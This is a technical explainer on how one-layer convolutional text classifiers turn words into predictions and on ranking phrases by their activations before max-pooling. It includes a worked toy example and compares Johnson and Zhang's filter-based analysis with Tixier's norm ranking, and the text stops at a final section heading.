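# Finding the phrases that drive a convolutional text classifier from its activations before pooling

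## How a convolutional text classifier turns words into a prediction

A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that sorts documents into categories. For example, it can sort reviews into positive and negative, questions by the kind of answer they need, or product descriptions by customs code. The network turns each word into a list of numbers and slides a short window along the text. At each position, every filter, which is a learned pattern of weights, computes one number from the words in the window. The network then keeps only the largest number each filter produced anywhere in the document, a step called global max-pooling, and computes the category from those numbers.

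People who use a convolutional text classifier often want to know which phrases influenced a particular prediction. The activations just before pooling are a natural place to look because each one still corresponds to a known stretch of text. The simplest method ranks these stretches by the norm (overall size) of their activations. Whether that ranking finds the phrases that influenced the prediction depends on how the classifier computes its output from the words.

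### Where the design came from and where people still use it

In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) built the ancestor of these networks to label single words rather than documents. They wanted one network that could learn several labeling tasks from nearly raw text. For most of the tasks, a fixed window around the word was enough. It failed for semantic role labeling, which marks who did what to whom, because a word's role depends on a verb that may be far outside the window. So they ran the window over the whole sentence and took the maximum of each feature across all positions. They chose the maximum over the average, reasoning that most words in a sentence have no bearing on the role of the word being labeled.

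Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used a slight variant of that network to classify whole sentences. The classifier had one layer of filters on top of word vectors that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. With little tuning, it improved on the best published results on four of seven benchmarks. The Google News vectors contributed substantially to accuracy, which on a set of movie reviews was 76.1% when the word vectors started out random and 81.0% when the Google News vectors were used unchanged.

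Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, are now used for most language work. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text, still teaches convolutional classifiers as a basic neural model that picks up key phrases, and presents transformers as the richer but more computationally demanding choice. Researchers also still use convolutional classifiers for comparison. *Adaptive feature interaction enhancement network for text classification*, for instance, timed several models on news texts, including a convolutional classifier and a transformer.

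Convolutional classifiers are also used in working systems. Kandappareddigari, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture*, describe one at Schneider Electric that assigns customs codes to short product descriptions. After the team rebalanced the training data, the classifier reached 98% accuracy on held-out descriptions, compared with 97% for a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence. The team also argues that transformers would cost much more to train and maintain, but it didn't train any, so the saving is an assumption. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) provides better evidence on cost. In its tests, small transformers fine-tuned for the task matched or beat prompted large models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded) on four benchmarks, at much lower cost and delay. The comparison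 didn't include a convolutional network, so it supports small specialized classifiers in general rather than convolutional ones in particular.

Convolutional text classifiers can also help train language models. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) train language models to map security reports to standard codes. When a model fails on a hard example, they show it the correct answer, ask it for a short justification, and use the good justifications as training data. A convolutional classifier helps decide which ones are good. On a balanced validation set, it agreed with the labels of a large language model judge 82.6% of the time. Of the 1,206 bad justifications it let through, 61% revealed that the model had access to the answer or the reference text. The classifier gave one of these, which contained the words "Considering the provided techniques", a 0.829 probability of being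 good. Anyone maintaining the filter would want to know which phrases led to that score.

### From words to a table of activations

The network stores a vector of *d* numbers for every word in its vocabulary. For a document of *s* words, it looks up each word's vector and stacks the vectors in order to form a matrix with *s* rows and *d* columns. Implementations usually fix *s* in advance, truncating longer documents and padding shorter ones with vectors of zeros (Tixier, 2017, *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*).

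Training can keep the word vectors fixed or adjust them to the task. Adjusting them can matter a lot for sentiment. In Kim's pretrained vectors, the nearest neighbor of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. After training on movie reviews, the nearest neighbor was "terrible".

A window of *h* words moves along the document one word at a time. The words in the window at each position form a region, also called a receptive field, and a document of *s* words has *s* − *h* + 1 regions. Manning's Stanford lecture *ConvNets for NLP and Tree Recursive Neural Networks* uses the seven-word text "tentative deal reached to keep government open". With *h* = 3, this text has five regions, from "tentative deal reached" to "keep government open". Some regions, such as "reached to keep", are not grammatical phrases.

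A filter is a block of *h* × *d* weights, one row of *d* weights for each slot in the window. To apply it to a region, the network multiplies every number in the region by the weight in the same place and adds everything up. Write $x_i$ for the vector of word *i* and $f_{jk}$ for the weights of filter *j* in slot *k*. The raw value of filter *j* on region *i* is

$$o_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{h} f_{jk} \cdot x_{i+k-1}$$

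where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing. Each term of the sum is the score of one word in one slot. In Manning's example, "tentative" has the vector (0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.4) and the first row of the filter is (3, 1, 2, −3), so the word scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.6 − 1.2 = −1.1. "Deal" scores −0.1 in the second slot and "reached" 0.2 in the third, and the region as a whole gets −1.0.

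Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, use this split into word scores to see what trained filters respond to. One of their filters, from a network trained on electronics reviews, gives "is surprisingly good" a score of 2.3 + 4.32 + 2.8 = 9.42. Replacing "surprisingly" with "not", which scores −3.4 in that position, lowers the total to 1.7. A method that scored "good" by itself would miss this drop.

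The network then adds a constant $b_j$, the filter's bias, and replaces negative results with zero. The replacement is the ReLU function, short for rectified linear unit: ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*). The result is the activation

$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(o_{ij} + b_j)$$

With $n_f$ filters, the activations form the pre-pooling matrix *C*, which has *s* − *h* + 1 rows and $n_f$ columns. Each column is a feature map, which lists one filter's values over all regions in order. Each row is a region vector, which describes one region's phrase with $n_f$ numbers, one from each filter.

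Published versions order these steps differently. Kim uses the formula above, Jacovi and colleagues apply ReLU after pooling, and Tixier adds the bias after ReLU. Swapping ReLU and pooling doesn't change the prediction, because both orders give the largest value, or zero if every value is negative. It does change the table before pooling, which keeps its negative entries in Jacovi and colleagues' version. It therefore helps to know which version produced the table before reading phrases from it.

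### From the table to a prediction

Global max-pooling takes the largest entry of each column:

$$p_j = \max_i C_{ij}$$

The pooled vector *p* has $n_f$ entries regardless of document length, so the final layer can have a fixed size. A filter's winning region is the region that supplied the filter's maximum value.

The final layer is linear. For a choice between two classes it multiplies each pooled value by an output weight and adds up, giving a score *z*, which the sigmoid function σ squeezes into a probability:

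$$z = \sum_j W_j\, p_j + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. For more than two classes, *W* has a row of weights for each class, and the softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Tixier points out that the sigmoid equals a two-class softmax in which one class always scores zero.

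Most networks use several window sizes, each with its own branch of filters and its own matrix *C*. The branches run in parallel, and the network joins their pooled values into one vector before the final layer. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wallace, 2015) illustrates this with a seven-word example and two filters for each of the window sizes 2, 3 and 4. The feature maps have lengths 6, 5 and 4, and pooling leaves six numbers, one per filter. Kim used sizes 3, 4 and 5 with 100 filters each, so the final layer predicts the class from 300 numbers. With word vectors of length 300, those filters have 360,000 weights. The table of word vectors is far bigger, with over five million numbers for the vocabulary of the movie reviews.

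Zhang and Wallace tested the effect of window size by training networks with a single window size and 100 filters on the same movie reviews. One-word windows, which ignore word order, gave 77.9% accuracy. Three-word windows gave 80.5%, seven-word windows 81.7%, and thirty-word windows 80.9%. Repeating the training of a standard network moved its average accuracy between 80.7% and 81.6%, so the differences among the longer windows are close to noise, but the gap between one word and three is larger than this variation. Much of what these networks gain over single words therefore comes from very short phrases.

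Training sets all of these numbers together. It starts with random filters and output weights, then repeatedly compares predictions with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This process, rather than a person, determines which phrases each filter responds to.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The rest of the discussion uses one tiny network, so that every method works on the same numbers. The document is "dull plot but truly superb acting", and the task is to judge whether the review is positive. There are six words, the window size is 2, and so there are five regions. The network has three filters and no biases. Many different word vectors and weights could produce the behavior below, so it is enough to give the word scores:

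- Filter 1 gives "dull" a score of 2.
- Filter 2 gives "truly" 1 and "superb" 2, in either slot.
- Filter 3 gives "plot" 2 in the first slot and 3 in the second, and gives "acting" 4 in the second slot.

All other scores are 0. For the region "dull plot", filter 1 produces 2 + 0 = 2, filter 2 produces 0, and filter 3 produces 0 + 3 = 3, because "plot" is in the second slot. In the next region, "plot but", "plot" is in the first slot, where filter 3 gives it only 2. No value is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and the published variants all yield the same table.

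| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull plot | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| plot but | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| but truly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| truly superb | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| superb acting | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Pooled value *p*** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Output weight *W*** | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Product** | −2 | +3 | 0 |

The score is −2 + 3 + 0 = +1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the network gives the review a 73% probability of being positive. Filter 1 detects complaints and filter 2 detects praise. Filter 3 responds to the topics that film reviews cover. Its pooled value is the largest of the three, but it has no effect on the score because its output weight is zero.

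### What an explanation of a prediction is

An explanation of a prediction is a claim about what produced it. For text, the explanation is usually a highlight, which gives each word or phrase a score meant to show how much it mattered. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

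In the small network, "superb acting" contributes nothing to the score, although most readers would accept it as the reason for a positive verdict. Max pooling discards its activation of 2 from filter 2 because "truly superb" produces a 3, and its activation of 4 from filter 3 is multiplied by an output weight of zero. The word "superb" affects the score only as part of "truly superb".

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse how persuasive an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. For example, a judge might be given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to rate an explanation would not need one. Showing that users make better decisions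 with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model but would still know nothing about its reasoning.

A common indirect test of an explanation deletes the words it ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note, without necessarily endorsing the assumption, that such tests assume the parts of the input contribute independently. Max-pooling violates this assumption because whether a region counts for a filter depends on the values of all the other regions.

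Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem and says conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A one-layer convolutional network is an easier case than most, because one can follow every number from the word vectors to the score. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that any method is faithful because the model looks transparent, and a ranking of phrases by their activations needs the same checking as any other explanation.

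## What the network knows about position before pooling, and what pooling discards

Reading phrases from the pre-pooling matrix *C* requires matching each row to the words it came from. With a single convolution layer this is easy, because the rows follow the order of the text. Row *i* comes from the window covering words *i* to *i* + *h* − 1. In the small network, row 4 describes words 4 and 5, "truly superb".

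### From rows back to words

A filter has the same weights at every position, so the values in a row depend only on the words in the window. "Truly superb" gets the vector (0, 3, 0) in row 4, and it would get the same vector in row 400 of a longer review. Only the row number records where the phrase was. Johnson and Zhang (2015) explain in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* that weight sharing lets the network learn a useful feature regardless of its location, and that the layer's output still preserves the location.

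One exception is the semantic role labeling network of Collobert and colleagues, who attach to each word its distance from the verb and from the word being labeled. The same phrase then gets different vectors in different places.

Some networks move the window by more than one word at a time. The length of the move is the stride, *t*. The number of rows is the number of moves plus one, for the starting position, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains:

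$$\text{rows} = \left\lfloor \frac{s-h}{t} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The brackets mean rounding down. Row *i* now starts at word (*i* − 1)*t* + 1. With a stride of 2, the small network would have three rows: "dull plot", "but truly" and "superb acting". No window would contain "truly superb", so filter 2 would reach an activation of only 2, and the score would drop from +1 to 0. A stride above 1 can therefore leave a phrase without a window that contains all of it. When the division leaves a remainder, no window covers the last words of the document.

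Padding shifts the rows. Without it, a word at the edge of the document appears in fewer windows than a word in the middle. In the small network, "dull" is in one window and "superb" is in two. Johnson and Zhang add *h* − 1 blank positions at each end to even this out. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, call the padded version a wide convolution. It has *s* + *h* − 1 rows instead of *s* − *h* + 1, and it works even when the sentence is shorter than the window. With *P* blanks in front and a stride of 1, row *i* starts at word *i* − *P*. Adding one blank at each end of the small network's input would give seven rows and move "dull plot" to row 2. Ignoring the shift would then place every phrase one word too late.

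Padding can also supply the maximum, in which case there is no phrase to report. If the padding vector is all zeros, a region of pure padding has a raw value of 0 and an activation of ReLU($b_j$). This activation is the maximum when the bias is positive and every real region has a negative raw value.

Truncation is simpler because the words it removes have no row and no influence. If the implementation keeps the first *s* words, the row numbers still match the original text. Tixier mentions that one can also keep the last or middle words, but then one has to add the number of words dropped from the front to each row number.

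One of Johnson and Zhang's networks, "bow-CNN", represents a region as a bag of words, which lists the words in the region without their order. Consecutive windows can then have identical contents, and the program skips ahead to avoid repeating them. Because the stride varies, the formula isn't enough to find each row's starting word, so the program has to store it.

### What the maximum leaves out

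Global max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each column and discards its position. If the small review had read "truly superb acting but dull plot", the pooled values would still be 2, 3 and 4, and the probability of a positive review still 73%. The network can't use the order of praise and complaint, which often matters to a human reader.

Pooling also discards how many times a phrase occurs. In "Dull plot but truly superb truly superb acting", filter 2 is high in more rows but never above 3, so the score stays at +1. Kalchbrenner and colleagues list both losses as disadvantages of the method.

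Third, pooling discards activations below each filter's maximum, such as the 2 that filter 2 gives "superb acting". These could still matter if the text were slightly different. If row 4 were removed from the table, filter 2's pooled value would fall from 3 to 2 rather than to 0, because "superb acting" would then have the filter's highest activation.

Some of the position information that pooling discards is easy to recover, because the program can record which row supplied each maximum, and the row number identifies the words. Collobert and colleagues did an early version of this. Their convolution layer produced 300 features per word, and they counted how many of the 300 maxima came from each position in a sentence. Most came from around the verb and the word being labeled. This is roughly what one would expect of a network that had learned the task, since it received the distances to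 both words as input. The count weights every filter equally, regardless of how the later layers use its value.

Recording the winners preserves their positions, but recovering the repetitions and runners-up requires keeping *C* itself. Some winners are also not meaningful. If all of a filter's activations are zero, every region ties for the maximum and the recorded row is arbitrary. Jacovi and colleagues call a winning region "accidental" if its value is low and it wins only because nothing else in the document scored higher, and they use a threshold to remove such regions.

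### At most one region per filter

Here is the table again, with the winning entries in bold.

| Row | Region | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull plot | **2** | 0 | 3 | Filter 1 |
| 2 | plot but | 0 | 0 | 2 | none |
| 3 | but truly | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 4 | truly superb | 0 | **3** | 0 | Filter 2 |
| 5 | superb acting | 0 | 2 | **4** | Filter 3 |

Each filter passes on only its maximum value, which comes from one region (if regions tie, any one of them is enough to produce it). A branch with $n_f$ filters therefore contributes to the prediction using values from at most $n_f$ regions, however long the document is. Fewer regions may matter, because one region can supply the maximum for several filters, and a maximum has no effect if its output weight is zero. In the small network, three regions supply maximums, but only those from "dull plot" and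 "truly superb" affect the score.

Kim's network had three branches of 100 filters, so at most 300 regions could contribute to the prediction. This limit has no effect on a 20-word sentence, which has only 51 regions across the three branches. A 1,000-word document would have 2,991 regions, and at least 2,691 of them would contribute nothing.

The same bound holds for any network that takes a maximum over a set of items. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) proved it in *PointNet* for a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes from unordered points. With *K* pooled values, a "critical set" of at most *K* points determines the output. Deleting any of the other points doesn't change the output, and neither does adding points whose values don't exceed the existing maxima.

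For text, the theorem applies to rows of *C* rather than to words, because deleting a word, unlike deleting a point, joins its neighbors and creates new regions. The word "but" is in no winning region of the small network, yet removing it would create a new region, "plot truly", with its own values. Those values are too low to win here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

*Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) argues for reading the features before pooling instead of looking only at the winning points. Away from the prominent parts of a shape, the choice of winning points looks nearly random and depends on how densely the surface was sampled. Features before pooling are more stable, but they measure a point's potential to contribute rather than its actual contribution. The same trade-off applies to phrases such as "superb acting".

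### Keeping several values per filter

Kalchbrenner and colleagues proposed *k*-max pooling to reduce these losses. It keeps the *k* largest values of each column in the order they occur in the text. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) gives an example in which 2-max pooling turns [3, 1, 5, 2] into [3, 5]. The output now distinguishes one strong match from two and preserves their order, but not the distance between them. The limit on regions rises to *k* × $n_f$.

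In the small network, 2-max pooling would keep 3 and 2 from filter 2, for "truly superb" and "superb acting". Both regions contain "superb", so the second value partly counts the same word again. From filter 3 it would keep 3 and 4, in that order because "dull plot", which has the value 3, comes earlier in the text. Each output weight therefore applies to the first or second kept value in text order, regardless of which is larger, and a trace-back has to match weights to values in that order.

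The evidence on whether this helps accuracy is mixed. On two-way sentiment classification of movie reviews, Kalchbrenner and colleagues' network reached 86.8%, compared with 77.1% for a network with a single maximum. The single-maximum network also did worse than a model that ignores word order and sums the word vectors (80.5%), which they thought was probably due to excessive pooling. But their own network also had a second convolution layer and other changes, so its lead can't be credited to the pooling alone. Zhang and Wallace provide a better test for one-layer networks on sentences because they varied only the pooling. They found that a single maximum was consistently better than *k* = 5, 10, 15 or 20. It also beat taking separate maxima over short stretches of the feature map.

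*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) tests pooling only the *n*-th highest value of each filter. Accuracy varied with *n* in no clear pattern, and the paper concludes that the size of an activation has no apparent relation to its importance. This is a weak argument against reading activations, because filters can adapt during training to a rule that passes on the third-highest value, for example. With ordinary max-pooling, the final layer still receives only the largest value from each filter.

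### Averages, and why topics need them

Average pooling replaces the maximum of each column with its mean, so any number of regions can affect the score. With the same weights, the small network's averages would be 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8, and the score would be −0.4 + 1.2 = +0.8. This score is the exact sum of the regions' contributions: −0.4 from "dull plot", +0.2 from "but truly", +0.6 from "truly superb" and +0.4 from "superb acting", which had no effect under max-pooling.

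If the review had another 95 regions that no filter responds to, the maxima and the score of +1 would not change. But the extra regions would shrink the average-pooled score to 0.04, giving the two classes nearly even odds.

A network can also have several pooling units. Johnson and Zhang cut the document into a fixed number of equal stretches, pool each one separately and join the results. The final layer has separate weights for each stretch, so it can treat a phrase near the beginning differently from the same phrase near the end. With max-pooling and *m* units, values from at most *m* × $n_f$ regions reach the final layer.

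They let held-out data choose the settings for two kinds of task, and the choices were very different.

| | Sentiment (movie and electronics reviews) | Topic (Reuters news, 55 topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Region size | 3 words | 20 words |
| Stride | 1 | 2 or more, variable |
| Pooling | maximum, 1 unit | average, 10 units |
| Filters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Better input | words in order | bag of words |

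(*A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the topic classifier 20 pooling regions. In the published paper there are 10, and 20 is the number of words in a region.)

Johnson and Zhang explain the difference by where the evidence lies in the text. A short phrase such as "A great movie!" can settle the sentiment of a review regardless of the rest, and taking the maximum over three-word regions preserves such a strong local signal. The topic of a news story depends on vocabulary spread over the whole text, so a wide window and an average suit it better. News stories also tend to put their crucial sentences first, which would explain the ten pooling units.

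The bag of words makes the wide window practical by reducing the number of weights. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a filter covering 20 words needs 600,000 weights if it keeps their order, but only 30,000 if it treats them as a bag. On the news task, the bag-of-words network had an error rate of 9.33%, against 9.96% for the one that kept word order. The settings were chosen together, so the results don't show how much each one matters.

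The topic classifier is much worse suited to finding phrases, because every region contributes, each row stands for 20 words in no particular order, and a row's effect depends on which tenth of the document it is in. A follow-up paper, *Semi-supervised Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization via Region Embedding* (Johnson and Zhang, 2015), likens regions of 3 words to phrases and regions of 20 words to sentences.

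### Stacked layers

Some networks apply a second convolution layer to the rows of the first. If both layers of a network have windows of 3, a row of the second layer combines three overlapping three-word regions and covers five words. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the general formula. For layers with window sizes $k_1, \dots, k_L$ and strides $t_1, \dots, t_L$, the number of words behind one final row is

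$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} t_i$$

With strides of 1, each layer widens the receptive field by its window size minus one. A stride of 2 doubles what every later layer adds, so the receptive field grows exponentially if every layer uses one.

Johnson and Zhang (2017) use this in *Deep Pyramid Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*. Their network alternates blocks of two convolution layers (window 3) with local max-pooling (window 3, stride 2). If the first layer reads three words at a time, the formula gives 7 words per row after the first block, 77 after the fourth and 637 after the seventh and last. The longest average document length among their eight datasets was 578 words, so by that stage the position of the winning row gives almost no information about which phrase was responsible.

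The span of words that influences each activation may be somewhat shorter than these totals suggest. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence within a receptive field follows a roughly Gaussian curve, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. However, they studied networks for visual tasks, and a fraction of 637 words may still be a long passage.

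Pooling between layers causes a further problem. Kalchbrenner and colleagues use *k*-max pooling at every level, with *k* depending on the length of the sentence. For an 18-word sentence and three layers, it keeps 12 values, then 6, then 3. Values that were far apart in the sentence become neighbors, and the next filter can combine them. A row may then describe two phrases with a gap between them, and finding those phrases requires recording the selected positions at every level and tracing them back to the words.

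Depth does improve accuracy somewhat. On the five larger datasets for which Johnson and Zhang compare the two, the deep pyramid network had error rates 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points lower than their one-layer network. The one-layer network is the special case with no blocks between the first layer and the final pooling, so each row still corresponds to a short phrase.

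## Two published ways to read phrases from region vectors

Phrases with large values in the pre-pooling matrix *C* show what a one-layer network responds to. In their 2015 paper on word order, Johnson and Zhang looked for large values in single columns, choosing the filters with the largest output weights for each class. In a set of notes, Tixier instead ranks whole rows by their norm. Tixier credits Johnson and Zhang with this approach, but the two procedures can pick different phrases from the same document.

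### Phrases that excite the most heavily weighted filters

To explain why their network classified sentiment better than older methods, Johnson and Zhang examined a network trained on 25,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, half positive (ratings of 4 or 5) and half negative (1 or 2). No product appeared in both the training and test sets, so the network couldn't do well on the test by remembering which products people liked.

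The network used three-word windows and 1,000 filters and, unlike Kim's, had no table of word vectors. It took each word as a one-hot vector of 30,000 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in that word's position. Three of these joined gave 90,000 numbers per region, which the convolution layer converted to 1,000. Johnson and Zhang call the 90,000 input numbers the "region vector", whereas here the term means the 1,000 output numbers. Anyone computing norms from their description needs to use the output, because the input has a norm of √3 for any three words in the vocabulary.

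The network misclassified 7.64% of the 25,000 test reviews. Johnson and Zhang also trained a support vector machine that gives a weight to each word, word pair and word triple in the training data and classifies a review by adding up the weights of those it contains. It misclassified 8.71% of the test reviews, or about 270 more than the network. A version of the network that ignored the order of words within each window misclassified 8.39%, so most of the network's lead over the support vector machine seems to come from word order within three-word windows.

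To see which phrases the network had learned to use, Johnson and Zhang took the five filters with the largest output weights for each class. For each filter, they listed regions from the training set that had a large value in its column. Here are some of their examples, with punctuation marks counting as words.

| Rank of output weight | Regions for the negative class | Regions for the positive class |
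|---|---|---|
| 1 | "return policy .", "completely useless ." | "love this product", "works perfectly !" |
| 2 | "but doesn't work" | "i am pleased", "super easy to" |
| 3 | "very disappointing !", "product is defective" | "it works perfect", "'m so happy" |
| 4 | "is so bad" | "highly recommended !" |
| 5 | "it has failed", "was very poor" | "is super fast", "am extremely satisfied" |

Nearly all of these phrases express a clear opinion. "Return policy" is neutral in itself, but reviewers who mention it often had a reason to send something back. The support vector machine also gave "returned" and "return" two of its ten largest weights for the negative class.

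In their follow-up paper, Johnson and Zhang say that each output component roughly represents a concept, such as a desire to recommend the product or a report of a faulty one. The fourth positive filter fits this well. The fifth is less clear, since "is super fast" and "am extremely satisfied" have a similar form but are about different things. Jacovi and colleagues later found that a single filter can detect several unrelated families of phrases. In a network trained on business reviews, 83% of the phrases that one filter scored highly belonged to a group containing intensified praise such as "was super intriguing". The other 17% began with words like "go wrong", which in those reviews usually followed "can't" or "won't". Two or three examples may therefore show only part of what a filter detects.

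Johnson and Zhang also conclude that regions in the same row of their table have vectors close to each other, because the vectors have a large value in the same component. This doesn't follow, because the remaining 999 components can differ. In the small network, "truly superb" has the vector (0, 3, 0) and "superb acting" has (0, 2, 4). Both are high on filter 2, but the distance between them is √17, or about 4.1. "Superb acting" is closer to "dull plot", whose vector is (2, 0, 3), at a distance of 3. A shared large component shows that one filter treats two phrases alike, but the network as a whole may still treat them differently.

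### How a filter recognizes a phrase it has never seen

The support vector machine could also use triples, but it relied mostly on single words. Of its 100 most heavily weighted features, 68 were single words, 28 were pairs and four were triples. The features with the largest weights included "poor", "useless" and "worst" for the negative class and "great" and "excellent" for the positive class.

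Single words can be ambiguous. "Satisfied" occurs in both "am very satisfied" and "am not satisfied", and a classifier needs at least one more word to tell them apart. The full three-word phrase distinguishes them, but most three-word phrases are rare, so the training data provides little evidence about any one of them. The classifier has no weight for a phrase that never occurs in training.

Giving more weight to long phrases doesn't solve this. Johnson and Zhang tested another classifier that first weights each feature by how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other. Sixty of the 100 largest weights belonged to three-word phrases. On the electronics reviews, its error rate was 8.11%, lower than the support vector machine's but higher than the convolutional network's. On news topics, it had the highest error rate of the methods they compared.

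Johnson and Zhang then searched the test set for three-word regions that had large values in heavily weighted filters, even though neither the full triple nor the pairs of words within it had occurred in training. Examples include "am entirely satisfied", "is blindingly fast", "best hub ever" and "were unacceptably bad". For these phrases, a classifier based on *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words) can use only the single words.

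Many of the examples have the form "am X satisfied" or "best X ever", where the two informative words are not adjacent. According to Johnson and Zhang, the network saw phrases such as "am very satisfied" and "am so satisfied" in training and learned to respond to "am X satisfied" for any X that isn't negative.

The appendix to Johnson and Zhang's follow-up paper proves that a single filter can represent such a pattern. Each slot of the window either requires a word from some group or forbids the words in a group. The filter gives +1 to each word in a required group, −1 to each word in a forbidden group and 0 to everything else. Its bias is 1 minus the number of required slots. For example, a filter for satisfied customers could have these weights:

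- Slot 1 requires "am" or "'m".
- Slot 2 forbids "not" and "never".
- Slot 3 requires "satisfied", "pleased" or "happy".

With two required slots, the bias is 1 − 2 = −1. "Am entirely satisfied" then gets 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. "Am not satisfied" gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and so does "am entirely finished", which lacks a word from the third group. ReLU turns negative totals into 0, so the activation is 1 for phrases that fit the pattern and 0 for all others.

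The filter works for any word in the second slot that isn't forbidden, including words outside the vocabulary, which Johnson and Zhang represent by a vector of zeros. So "entirely" doesn't need to have appeared next to "satisfied" in the training data. With their vocabulary of 30,000 words, this one filter would cover 2 × 29,998 × 3, or almost 180,000 triples. A classifier based on *n*-grams would need a separate weight for each triple.

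The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Training can produce something similar, though, such as the filter from Jacovi and colleagues that scored "is surprisingly good" far above "is not good". They trained their network on the same collection of electronics reviews, and the filter scored "am very satisfied" at 9.26, "am not satisfied" at 3.69 and "am very disappointed" at 2.3. This filter is less strict than the one in the proof because it still gives positive scores to phrases that don't fit.

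The examples of unseen phrases have two limitations as evidence. Johnson and Zhang chose examples that fit certain patterns, and although they mention that there were many more, they don't report how many or how often an unseen phrase misled the network. They also infer that a region contributes to the prediction because it has a large value in a heavily weighted filter. This is likely but not certain, because max pooling keeps only the filter's largest value in the review. If another phrase has a larger value, "am entirely satisfied" contributes nothing through that filter.

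How much a classifier gains from this ability depends on the task. In *Automatically Learning Construction Injury Precursors from Text*, Baker, Hallowell and Tixier (2019) trained a support vector machine and a convolutional network on accident reports. The support vector machine also relied mostly on single words, yet it scored higher on average for all three outcomes on which they could compare the two. They think detecting certain keywords and key phrases was enough for those tasks.

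### Ranking regions by their norm

Tixier's notes present a simpler way to find phrases. Tixier wrote them while learning the subject and calls them a work in progress. Their running example uses 50,000 movie reviews, half for training and half for testing. Tixier published the accompanying code as *deep learning NLP* under the username Tixierae. It includes an implementation of Kim's network for these reviews.

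The procedure applies to a trained network and one document:

1. Run the network on the document and keep the pre-pooling matrix *C*.
2. Take each row of *C* as the vector of one region and compute its norm.
3. Sort the regions by norm, from highest to lowest.
4. Report the words covered by the regions at the top.

If $c_i$ is row *i* of *C*, its norm in the usual sense is

$$\lVert c_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n_f} C_{ij}^2}$$

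The procedure takes little extra compute because the network already computes *C* when it makes a prediction. It needs no gradients and no further runs on altered text. It also doesn't need the output weights, so one could apply it to the convolution layer alone.

Tixier lists "awful picture quality", "worst movie ever" and "poorly written and acted" among the phrases the method finds for negative movie reviews. For positive reviews, the phrases include "visually beautiful", "ending quite satisfying" and "cool journey".

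However, these are selected examples, and the notes contain no measurements of how many top-ranked phrases looked irrelevant, how the ranking compares with a random choice of phrases, or whether removing the phrases changes the prediction. The examples make the method plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but they don't show that it is faithful to the network.

The notes also don't specify which norm to use, and the choice can change the ranking. For example, if one region has the vector (3, 0, 0) and another has (2, 2, 0), the formula above gives 3 and about 2.83, so the first region ranks higher. Adding up the absolute values instead gives 3 and 4, which puts the second region first. Compared with a plain sum, squaring generally favors regions that strongly excite a few filters over those that moderately excite many.

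In networks with several branches, norms may also be hard to compare across branches. Filters with longer windows add up more word scores, and one branch may have larger activations than another for reasons unrelated to the document. Tixier's examples range from two to four words, so they probably come from more than one branch, but the notes give no method for comparing norms across branches. Ranking each branch separately would avoid the comparison but produce several lists.

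A third detail is the position of the bias. Tixier's formula adds it after ReLU, so a filter that doesn't match a region still gives that region a value equal to the bias. If the bias is −2, a region without a match has an entry of −2, which adds 4 to the sum of squares. A region that the filter matches with a value of 2 has an entry of 2 − 2 = 0, so the filter would raise the norm only for the region without the match. Adding the bias before ReLU, as Kim does, prevents this by keeping every entry at zero or above.

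### The same document under both procedures

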